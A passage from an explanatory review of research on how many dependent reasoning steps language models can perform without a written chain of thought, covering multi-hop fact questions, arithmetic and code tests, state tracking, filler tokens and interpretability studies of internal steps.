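Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built the SOCRATES dataset to exclude such cases. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of them. If the bridge was a country, they also dropped questions where GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku could guess the country from the name of the person or university alone.

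Further checks depended on the model under test. The researchers left out a question if the model still answered it correctly when "the person" replaced the name, or if the model wrote down the bridge before the answer. Their measure, latent composability, is the share of questions a model answers correctly among the remaining ones for which it knows both single facts.

Without these precautions, composability on similar questions was about three times as high. In an earlier dataset that other researchers had used for the same purpose, the starting point and answer appeared together in a public training corpus for about 85% of the questions.

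The two best of the 41 models they tested show a striking difference between types of bridge.

| Model | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4o reached 92.8% on the whole dataset, so the questions are not too hard for it. Without a chain of thought, it can usually identify the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but it can rarely identify who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a person was born. Both kinds of question take two hops, and the scores count only cases where the model gets each fact right on its own.

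The overall score is low mostly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions go through a year. Only 166 go through a country, because the search for shared documents removed most of the others. Those 166 questions are still enough to rule out luck as the reason for such a gap. But 101 of them are about the anthem of a university's country, so the score of over 80% may not hold for other questions about countries.

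Yang and colleagues speculate that models have more often seen facts about countries together or in combination. This fits the results of Karmim and colleagues, though nobody has tested it on these models. The number of possible bridges is unlikely to be the reason, because Nobel Prizes go back only to 1901, so there are fewer suitable years than countries.

They also examined OLMo 7B, an open model whose training data is public, so they could check directly that it had never seen the starting point and the answer together. At some point in training, it correctly answered 13 of 110 such two-hop questions, either after learning both single facts or while learning them. Even a fairly small model can therefore combine some facts that it has only seen separately.

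### Up to six hops

Neither study tests chains longer than two hops. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of up to six hops on 15 open models with their written reasoning switched off, and reports detailed results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. The chains come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with 200 for each length. "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" is a two-hop example.

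In one condition, the models had to rely on memory, and a chain counted only if the model could recall every fact in it. In another, the prompt contained the facts, with invented names replacing the real ones, mixed in with 16 other chains that used the same relations. At two hops, all three models scored 100% with the facts in the prompt but 37–64% from memory. At four hops, none scored above 12% from memory, while Kimi reached 81% with the facts in the prompt.

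The scores from memory may even be too high because, unlike Yang and colleagues, Detkov and colleagues did not search training documents for shortcuts. They did remove chains in which Wikidata directly linked two items that were not neighbours in the chain.

These scores can show whether accuracy declines gradually or hits a ceiling. The models know every fact from memory, so any failure must come from joining the facts. A chain of *k* hops has *k* − 1 joins. If each join succeeded independently with the same probability *q*, accuracy would be *q*^(*k* − 1). The two-hop score would then equal *q*, which is 0.37 for the weakest model and 0.64 for the strongest.

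| Hops | Predicted from *q* = 0.37 | Predicted from *q* = 0.64 | Measured from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 64% | 37–64% |
| 4 | 5% | 26% | at most 12% |
| 6 | 1% | 11% | 2–6% |

The weakest model's results could fit this simple account. The strongest model does worse at four hops than the account predicts, so later joins are probably less reliable than the first. Joining is already unreliable at two hops, so there is no depth up to which it works well before failing. By six hops, guessing might explain most of the few correct answers.

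When the facts are in the prompt, the results come closer to showing a depth limit. The table shows Kimi's accuracy and the fraction of it that remains after each additional hop.

| Hops | Kimi's accuracy | Share of the accuracy at one hop fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 99% |
| 4 | 81% | 82% |
| 5 | 58% | 72% |
| 6 | 29% | 50% |

For Kimi, each hop after the third is less reliable than the one before. If every hop were as reliable as the first three, Kimi would still score about 98% at six hops. Guessing the end of one of the 17 chains at random would be right about 6% of the time, so Kimi is still better than chance at six hops. DeepSeek's accuracy falls more steeply, from at least 94% at three hops to chance at five, and Nemotron's reaches chance at six.

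This resembles GPT-5.4's decline between about two and five dependent lookups on star graphs without examples. The models and tasks differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Still, it is better evidence for a shared limit than the failure on invented couples, because here, as on the star graphs, the model reads all the links from its prompt.

Detkov and colleagues' own graph test suggests the opposite, because models that follow two facts through a prompt without error usually failed at two hops on a graph. The researchers gave these models random graphs of 50 to 60 nodes, with an average of about three neighbours per node, and asked for any node exactly two hops from a given one. The models correctly named a direct neighbour in at least 99% of cases, but a node two hops away in only 9–40%. A randomly chosen node would be right roughly one time in seven, so the weakest scores are no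 better than guessing.

However, the graph question requires more than following two links. The model must pick one of several routes and check that no shorter one leads to the same node, whereas a factual question specifies a single relation to follow at each step. The number of hops alone evidently does not determine how hard a question is, even when all the information is in the prompt.

In a third condition, the prompt contained the facts with their real names. The three models scored 36–71% at six hops, far higher than with invented names or from memory. This does not necessarily mean that they reasoned more deeply, because with real names a model can use general knowledge to choose among the 17 possible answers. For example, if a chain starts with a French film, it is more likely to end in France than in Japan.

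### How much retrieval explains

Memory could make hops harder in two ways. A model may store facts in a form that the next hop can't use, as Shi's experiments suggest, or each retrieval may take more layers than a lookup in the prompt. The second explanation fits Yao and colleagues' finding that their networks needed an extra layer for each hop. But it does not easily explain why GPT-4o succeeds with countries and fails with years, or why Shi's training method helped so much without adding any layers.

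Some models fail even when the prompt contains every fact they need. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), a later paper in the same series as Ye and colleagues' study of word problems, tested models with eight billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and matched three more people to them by shared birth year. The models had to say when one of the added people was born. None reliably did better than guessing among the three years, which is right a third of the time.

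*Composition Collapse* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5-7B failed to combine facts in 88.9% of cases when all the facts were in the prompt, and in 55–100% of cases at the same depths when it had to recall them from memory. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is combining facts, not retrieving them. The comparison is weak because the questions from memory were about real dates, while those with facts in the prompt were about invented families, numbers and positions. The 88.9% figure also covers only the 21.8% of cases with facts in the prompt where the model answered all the single-fact questions correctly.

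DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron score perfectly on two-hop questions when both facts are in the prompt, so larger, more fully trained models can combine two facts. When these models fail at two hops without the facts in the prompt, a retrieval failure is a better explanation than a limit on the number of steps. Retrieval does not explain why they also fail at five or six hops with every fact in the prompt, and a step limit remains a plausible cause of those failures.

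## Direct-answer tests in arithmetic and code

A step limit could explain why models lose track of chains of five or six facts in a prompt. If the same limit applies to other kinds of reasoning, a model should also fail at five or six dependent calculations or lines of code when it has to answer without writing out the intermediate steps. Researchers have run many such tests on already trained models, but most of the tests change other things along with the number of dependent steps.

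### School mathematics

Kurtulush tested three open models on five common benchmarks, with and without a chain of thought. For direct answers, Kurtulush told the models to give only the answer and cut off their output after 32 tokens, or 64 on MATH, a benchmark of harder competition problems. With a chain of thought, the models could write up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows accuracy on 800 problems from each of the two mathematics benchmarks.

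| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, CoT | MATH, direct | MATH, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14% | 74% | 5% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 23% | 91% | 17% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 40% | 94% | 32% | 87% |

On two sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about facts and science, a chain of thought added at most 4.6 percentage points to accuracy. The models already got 69–95% of these right without one, so there was little room for improvement.

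For the question of depth, the accuracy at each step count is more useful than these totals. Kurtulush counted the calculator steps in the GSM8K solutions and the equations in the MATH solutions. These are Qwen 2.5-32B's results:

| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, CoT | MATH, direct | MATH, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
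| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

With a chain of thought, accuracy hardly depends on the number of steps, so the longer problems are not much harder to understand. The decline in direct-answer accuracy must therefore come from having to solve them without writing out the steps.

Accuracy declines gradually on MATH. On GSM8K it drops a lot after three steps, but the groups are too coarse to show the shape of the drop. A model that solved 54% of four-step problems and none of the deeper ones would still average 18% in the third group if a third of that group's problems had exactly four steps. The last group has only 14 GSM8K problems, and the model solved one of them.

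The step counts are also rough. GSM8K problems are meant to take at least two steps, yet 48 of the 800 fall into the one-step group. The count must therefore miss some steps, which may be why one-step problems look no easier than those with two or three. The count can also overstate depth. For example, finding the total cost of four pens and three books takes three calculations, but the two multiplications don't depend on each other, so the depth is only two.

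Kurtulush asked another model, Gemma 2-27B, to check the labels for the type of computation each benchmark requires. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.293, below the target of 0.7. This casts doubt on comparisons between benchmarks, but not directly on the table above, because Gemma did not check its step counts. Gemma also agreed with 96% of the GSM8K labels and 87% of the MATH labels. Most of the disagreement came from the science questions and the programming benchmark.

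The 32-token limit doesn't prevent written steps either. "12 × 5 = 60, 60 + 8 = 68" fits within it, so a model that ignored the instructions could have written out a short calculation. That would raise scores on shallow problems more than on deep ones and make the decline in accuracy with depth look steeper.

The models may have seen some of the problems in training, so Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with changed names and numbers. Qwen 2.5-32B's direct accuracy fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, while its accuracy with a chain of thought fell by only 3.6 points. Kurtulush concludes that memorization does not explain the benefit of a chain of thought, which is right, since that benefit grew on the changed problems. But direct accuracy fell by nearly a quarter, so memorization may well have helped with some direct answers. The repeat test compares only overall scores, so it doesn't show whether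 memorization helped more on shallow problems.

Kurtulush registered the hypotheses in advance, but had already seen Qwen 2.5-7B's scores on GSM8K and on one of the multiple-choice sets. This only slightly weakens the evidence that scores decline with depth, because Kurtulush had not yet broken them down by step count. A greater weakness is that the largest model tested has 32 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how many steps a frontier model can do.

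### Sums of looked-up numbers

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested larger models on a simpler task. The prompt included a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. It then listed some of the words, and the model had to add up their numbers. The paper looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

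Without a chain of thought, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 handled more than six words, although they have 670 billion and about a trillion parameters respectively. The paper's introduction gives a lower limit for DeepSeek-V3, reporting that it fails at four. With written reasoning, the limits are far higher: over 100 words for DeepSeek-R1 (the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3), 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5.

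Six is close to the limits on star graphs, but the agreement means little. A model can look up all six words' numbers at once, because none depends on another, and then add them in pairs over three rounds. The task therefore needs only about four dependent steps, and Sinha and colleagues point out that it is in theory parallelizable. A model might still add the numbers one after another, but the test can't show whether it does.

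The number six also depends on the pass mark. Sinha and colleagues give a formula for the case in which every step succeeds independently with the same probability *p*. The number of steps at which overall accuracy falls to *s* is then

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

For a model that reaches 80% at six steps, the per-step accuracy *p* is about 0.963. Its accuracy would fall to 50% at about 19 steps, so lowering the pass mark from 80% to 50% would roughly triple the measured "limit" without any change in the model. The formula is only an illustration, and real models do not have a constant error rate. But it shows why a single threshold can't distinguish a fixed depth limit from a gradual decline in accuracy.

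### Filler tokens

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a post from December 2025, covers stronger models and also tests whether they are limited by too few layers or just by too few tokens to compute over. The researcher had models answer mathematics problems immediately, in some tests adding meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Dots, dummy Latin text and repeating the problem five times worked about as well as counting. When the researcher told the model to expect filler but included none, accuracy was 45.8%, so the improvement came from the extra tokens and not from the wording of the prompt.

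Meaningless filler text can help with a calculation because each token has its own position in the network. With 300 filler tokens, the model has 300 extra positions where it can do calculations in parallel. It might work out the cost of the pens at one position and the cost of the books at another. The extra positions add no layers, though, so the longest possible chain of dependent computations stays the same.

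Filler is fixed in advance, so unlike the tokens of a chain of thought, it can't carry a result back to the first layer. According to the post, filler therefore can't overcome a limit set by the number of layers, though it can help with problems that have many dependent steps. A model might use the extra positions to combine steps in parallel, as in pointer doubling, or to do each calculation more reliably.

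The post's second set of problems shows how small an improvement in reliability would be enough. It consists of computer-generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, for example

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means division rounded down. This example has six operations. The model can work out the first bracket separately, but the other five operations have to happen in order:

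| Order | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −35 × 23 | −805 |
| 2 | −805 // 30 | −27 |
| 3 | −27 × −68 | 1,836 |
| 4 | −65 − 1,836 | −1,901 |
| 5 | 133 − −1,901 | 2,034 |

Opus 4.5 answered 46% of such problems correctly when it saw each problem once and 60% when it saw each ten times. If a problem has six operations that succeed independently, raising the success rate per operation from about 88% to 92% would be enough to produce this gain. The results are not broken down by the number of operations or by the longest chain, so they don't show how accuracy changes with either or whether there is a ceiling. But they make a hard ceiling at two or three operations unlikely for this model, since every problem requires a chain of at least three.

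The effect varies a good deal between models. The table shows the accuracy on the arithmetic problems.

| Model | Problem once | Problem ten times | With filler (counting to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 68% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 60% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 14% | 14% |

Filler does not help DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o, and it makes Gemini 3 Pro much worse on this set, although it helped Gemini 3 Pro on the competition problems. A direct-answer score therefore depends on how much text surrounds the question and on whether the model has learned to use that text. Measuring depth with a single prompt format may underestimate some models and not others.

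A chain of thought gives a model both written intermediate results and more computation. Kurtulush's experiment can't separate the two, as Kurtulush acknowledges, but the filler results help. On the competition problems, adding 300 filler numbers raised Opus 4.5's score by six points, while written reasoning raised it to 90.6%. Extra parallel computation, at least in the form that filler provides, therefore accounts for only a small part of what this model gains from written reasoning.

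Opus 4.5 immediately solved 80–90% of the problems in several older competition sets, including MATH, and did no worse on the hard problems than on the easy ones. It had probably memorized them, so the researcher had to assemble a new set. Kurtulush's models do not show this pattern, since their direct accuracy on MATH is low and falls with depth. But repeating Kurtulush's experiment with a current model would require new problems.

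### Writing code and predicting its output

Code allows two quite different tests. Consider a program of three lines:

```
x = 3
y = x * 4
z = y - 5
```

To predict the final value of `z` immediately, a model has to multiply 3 by 4 and subtract 5 from the result, which takes two latent steps. It can write the program without knowing that `y` is 12 or `z` is 7, because the computer will work out the values. When the model writes the third line, it can also look back at the second to see what `y` stands for.

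In HumanEval, the programming benchmark in Kurtulush's study, models write functions from descriptions. Even without a chain of thought, the models could write up to 256 tokens of code. The study therefore compares writing code immediately with explaining it first, and neither condition isolates latent reasoning.

The results also vary in direction between models. Explaining first raised Qwen 2.5-32B's score by 23.2 points and Llama 3.1-8B's by 9.1, but lowered Qwen 2.5-7B's by 28.7, from 74.4% to 45.7%. Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop and does not attribute it to depth.

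Kurtulush also reports that Qwen 2.5-32B's direct accuracy on HumanEval falls from 28.6% to 17.7% and then to zero as the code is more deeply nested. These figures appear to be wrong, because together they amount to 26 correct functions out of 164, or 15.9%. Kurtulush withdrew that total because the scoring software had rejected correct code, and the corrected total is 62.2%. Without a corrected breakdown by depth, these results don't show that accuracy falls with nesting.

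An older result has a similar weakness as evidence of latent depth. Kurtulush cites a 2021 finding that Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, became two to three times less likely to write a correct program with each operation added to the description. But Codex wrote every operation into the program, so it may have failed more often because it had trouble keeping track of a long specification.

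Output prediction comes closer to what is needed. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) had models predict the final values of the variables in human-written programs. Qwen 2.5-32B got 77% of the values right when answering directly and 90% with a chain of thought. Llama 3.3-70B improved from 70% to 87%, and GPT-4o-mini from 67% to 75%. These gaps are much smaller than on GSM8K, perhaps because many variables get their final value from a single simple assignment. The scores average these variables with ones that depend on a long chain of assignments, so they can't show how accuracy changes as chains get longer.

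*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) relates accuracy to the length of the computation, measured by the number of decisions a program makes as it runs, such as each check of an `if` statement inside a loop. Accuracy falls noticeably up to three decisions and partly recovers between about five and 15. It is lower overall for programs with more decisions, but the relationship is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.129. A randomly chosen incorrect prediction involves more decisions than a randomly chosen correct one only about 56% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro shows no decline.

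A limit of about seven steps would not produce this pattern. However, a single latent step could cover many decisions. A loop that counts the even numbers in a list makes a decision for each number, but none of these decisions depends on another, so a model could make them all in parallel. Also, Gemini 3 Pro normally reasons before it answers, and if it did so here, its steady accuracy is not evidence about latent depth.

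*CodeSense* (2025) uses a more suitable design, with questions about a program's state after the first, second and third statements of real code. But the third statement may not depend on the first two, so measuring latent depth would also require tracing which values each statement uses.

### Keeping track of a changing state

Running a program mostly means keeping track of values as they change. Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, tested a simple version of this with rules such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk." At each turn, the model received one or more actions and had to name the resulting state. Two actions required two lookups, the second depending on the result of the first.

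In a system of four states and five actions, performance collapsed when the models had to handle two actions per turn instead of one. Much of it returned when they could reason in writing. The collapse doesn't show that the models could not take two steps without writing, because Samiei and colleagues describe it in terms of task accuracy, which counts a turn as correct only if all earlier turns were also correct. A model that handled two actions correctly 80% of the time would have a task accuracy of only 11% after ten turns. Detkov and colleagues found perfect two-hop scores with facts in the prompt, which suggests that larger models can take two steps.

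The same study shows that some steps are harder than others. With one action per turn, Gemini 2.5 Flash made no errors over 50 turns in a system with 40 states and two actions, but its task accuracy fell to about 50% in a system with two states and 40 actions. Both systems have 80 rules. Samiei and colleagues think the right rule is harder to find when 40 similar ones begin with the same state.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied state tracking in agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of commands. Their agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. At the start, it saw which files were locked. After every second command, a background job switched a random file between locked and unlocked and announced which file had changed, but not its new state. To know whether a file was locked, the agent had to start from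 the file's last known state and reverse it for each later switch.

The agent was either allowed up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning before each command or required to give the command directly, in at most 12 tokens. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with 1.4–2.3% with reasoning. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 15.2% and 3.4–4.8%.

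Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the models directly whether a file was locked. They measured how often a randomly chosen locked file got a higher "locked" score than a randomly chosen unlocked one, where guessing gives 0.5. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when nothing had switched the lock since its last stated value. After an odd number of switches, it scored 0.28, so it tended to repeat the old value. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.85 and 0.56 in the same two conditions.

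These failures occur after far too few steps for a limit of five to eight steps to explain them. An episode had only three switches spread over four files, so most of the failures must have involved a single reversal. Many of the wrong commands involved no reversal at all. In the direct runs of Qwen3-8B, 106 of 112 violations involving log files concerned a file whose last stated value was "locked" and had not changed since. When the agent received an accurate table of all the locks just before the command, 32% of its attempts were still violations. The agent evidently has trouble acting correctly on a known fact as well as working out the fact.

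In a separate test on saved situations, the researchers also replaced the reasoning with the same number of dots. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 47% of attempts with dots, 49% with no reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning, though each figure comes from only about 50 attempts. When given reasoning written for a version where a locked file was unlocked, the model moved the file in 43 of 114 cases, but it never did so with its own reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore affects the action, and extra token positions alone do not help this small model.

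### Procedures with written steps

Some studies that appear to measure a depth limit had the models write out their steps. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on arithmetic procedures of five to 95 steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% at five steps to 20% at 95. But the models were instructed to show every step and intermediate value, and they could write more than 32,000 tokens. The decline therefore reflects how reliably models carry out a long written procedure and is not evidence about latent depth.

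Part of the drop in accuracy comes from outputs with no readable answer rather than from wrong calculations. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between five and 95 steps, which could account for more than half of the drop. The number of steps is also a poor measure of what the answer depends on. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are *x* = 8 and *y* = 7, and the five steps add *y* once, subtract it three times, then add it again. One of the subtractions has no effect and the other steps cancel out, so the answer is *x*.

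Sinha and colleagues show that accuracy can fall with length even when each pass has to do only one step. They gave models one word per turn, and the models wrote the new running total each time. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth it had made at least one mistake in more than half of the runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, 86% of runs would still have had no mistakes by then. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Chain-of-thought prompting did not prevent this, but Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before each answer did not have the problem.

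### Ceilings and slopes

In the star-graph experiments, a ceiling means near-perfect accuracy up to some depth and chance-level accuracy just beyond it. None of the arithmetic or code tests shows this pattern.

| Result | Pattern | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtulush, mathematics | slope | accuracy falls with step count, but the groups are coarse |
| Sinha and colleagues, sums in one turn | neither | one pass mark, and most of the steps are independent |
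| Filler tokens, arithmetic | neither | five to seven operations, not separated by depth |
| *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* | neither | average over variables of all depths |
| *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* | weak slope | decisions can be independent |
| Samiei and colleagues | neither | only one and two actions compared, with errors adding up over turns |
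| Mouseli and Moayedi | neither | failures at one step or none |
| Panda and colleagues | slope | written steps, so not latent depth |

Qwen 2.5-32B allows a rough comparison between graph planning and arithmetic. After Xu and colleagues trained it on star graphs, it was almost perfect at a depth of four, or about three dependent lookups, and at chance at five. In Kurtulush's test, the instruction-tuned version solved about half of the GSM8K problems with two or three steps and 18% of those with four to six. Accuracy on arithmetic was therefore lower than on star graphs for shallow problems, but it fell less abruptly with depth.

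The difference may come from training more than from the subject. Xu and colleagues trained their model on one depth at a time, whereas nobody trained the model tested on word problems specifically to answer them without writing out the steps, and the arithmetic it had learned from ordinary text covered many depths. GPT-5.4 on star graphs and Kimi on invented facts also had no special training for the task, and their accuracy declined gradually too. A fair comparison would train the same model in the same way on both kinds of problem.

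## What model internals show about the steps taken

A model could lose accuracy at the same depth on word problems and star graphs for different reasons, even if it was trained in the same way on both. It might run out of layers in one domain and store a result in an unusable form in the other. A model can also reach a correct answer in different ways. If it names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it may have worked out Texas first or used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers who want to count the steps have to look inside the network.

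### Reading and changing internal states

A probe is a small model trained to predict something, such as the name of a state, from the network's activations at one position and layer. If it succeeds only from a certain layer upwards, the information probably became available around that layer. This does not show that the network uses the information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although writing even numbers takes no planning. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be in a form that the probe can't read.

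Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers replace part of the internal state with the matching part from a run on another prompt, then let the forward pass continue. If replacing "Texas" with "California" in the internal state changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, the answer depends on that part of the state. The network may still have other routes to the same answer, and a strong artificial change can put it into a state it would never reach on its own.

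Circuit tracing is meant to recover all the steps between the prompt and the answer. Researchers train a substitute for the network's feed-forward layers. It is built from features, units that each respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "night". For a given prompt, they calculate how much each feature contributes to the others and to the answer. The resulting map describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real network until patching confirms it. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the network attended to some tokens more than others.

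Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe are successes. These cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often the model uses it.

### Two routes to Austin

In the map for the Dallas question, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, while those for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a question about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. The model therefore does take two steps, but the map also contains direct links from Dallas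 to Austin, so a shortcut operates at the same time.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested more questions with a simpler tool, which they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the internal state affects the words the model writes at that point or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. Applying this calculation to a single state gives a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write.

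In one example, the model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the spider component for the ant component changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-hop questions, swaps like this produced the predicted new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the remaining trials, the model may have reached its answer another way, or the lens may have captured the intermediate fact poorly.

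To check whether the spider component simply contains some of the answer "8", the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate fact took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model finds the animal first and then its number of legs.

The experiments also show that a probe can mislead, because most of what it detects may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. The researchers built probes for the intermediate facts and split each one into the part that the lens captures, about 10–15% of its variance, and the rest. Across 90 questions, swapping the small part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the small part fixed.

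### When the bridge comes too late

Models often fail to join two facts that they know. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied these failures in *Hopping Too Late*. They used questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could still answer without the song title or without the word "performer", then compared correct answers with failures in which the model knew both facts separately.

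The researchers read each internal state by copying it into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. The table shows the average layer at which this method first revealed the bridge in states from the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine". The last column gives the share of failures in which the method revealed the correct final answer in states from the end of the question.

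| Model | Layers | Bridge appears, correct cases | Bridge appears, failures | Failures with the answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 52% |

Biran and colleagues conclude that the model likely fails because it finds the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second hop. The averages support this only weakly. The bridge appears clearly later in failures for Llama 3 8B, but slightly earlier for two of the six models. The averages also leave out the many questions for which the method never revealed the bridge.

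Their better evidence comes from back-patching, in which they copied the state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and let the forward pass continue from there. This in effect gives the model more layers. For up to 66% of the failures, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. But a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs at each position, so some of these repairs may be luck, and the model itself has no way to select the right pair.

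If the explanation is right, the models run out of layers that can look up the second fact, though they still have other layers left. In Llama 3 70B's failures, the bridge appears on average at layer 29 of 80, which leaves 51 layers. Adding layers might not help if training did not also store the facts in them.

Some failures must have another cause. In a third to two thirds of the failures, the correct answer was readable inside the model even though the model wrote something else. The reading method may exaggerate this share, because it copies the state into a second run, whose layers could complete the lookup themselves. But Pan and colleagues describe a study with similar evidence, which found that errors often occur when the features for the bridge become so strong in the higher layers that they outweigh the answer. Shi's experiments suggest yet another cause, which is that the bridge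 is in a form the second lookup can't use.

### Parallel paths in addition

Arithmetic shows more clearly that the network's steps differ from the steps on paper. Students learn to add 36 and 59 by adding the ones, carrying 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses two parallel paths, neither of which depends on a carry. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95.

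When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the addition method taught in school, including carrying the 1. Counting the steps in a model's explanation therefore can't replace examining its internals.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes another parallel method. The network represents each number as a set of positions on circles, which together determine the number. An addition module works out the sum separately for each circle. On a circle with ten positions, for instance, 6 + 8 ends at 4, because the count starts again after every ten.

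Even when a model uses a parallel method for one addition, the next operation still depends on the result. In `(4 + 5) * 3`, Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to write "9". Other features detect that the expression continues, and the 9 then feeds into the multiplication. The model can therefore use the same addition features for a final answer or an intermediate step.

Gurnee and colleagues followed a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, in Claude Opus 4.5, with layer numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 all begin to rise in the lens's ranking at about the same depth, but 21 reaches the top around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching confirmed that the same depths matter for the calculation. This is the clearest example in a commercial model of dependent steps happening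 one after another within a forward pass.

One calculation can't establish how many such steps would fit. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens gives meaningful intermediate content only between about layers 38 and 92. At eight layers per result, that leaves room for about seven steps, close to GPT-5.4's limit on star graphs. But the first result here reached the top only at layer 71, and counting from there gives three. The spacing is also imprecise, because the researchers examined only 25 layers, so a gap of eight is just two measurements. Three is probably too low, since Opus 4.5 immediately solves about half of the generated problems with five to seven operations.

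### Planning for later words

Star graphs test planning, and models also seem to plan when they write ordinary text. Hanna and Ameisen studied this in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They say a model is doing latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also change the words in between so that the later word fits, which they call backward planning.

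In their simplest test, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to work out "accountant" before it writes the article, so both steps happen in one forward pass. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

In the models that succeeded, features for "accountant" activated other features that make "an" more likely. Switching off the "accountant" features made the models choose "an" less often. When a model had failed, making these features five times as strong greatly improved its choices. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. So there must be at least one stage between the planned word and the article.

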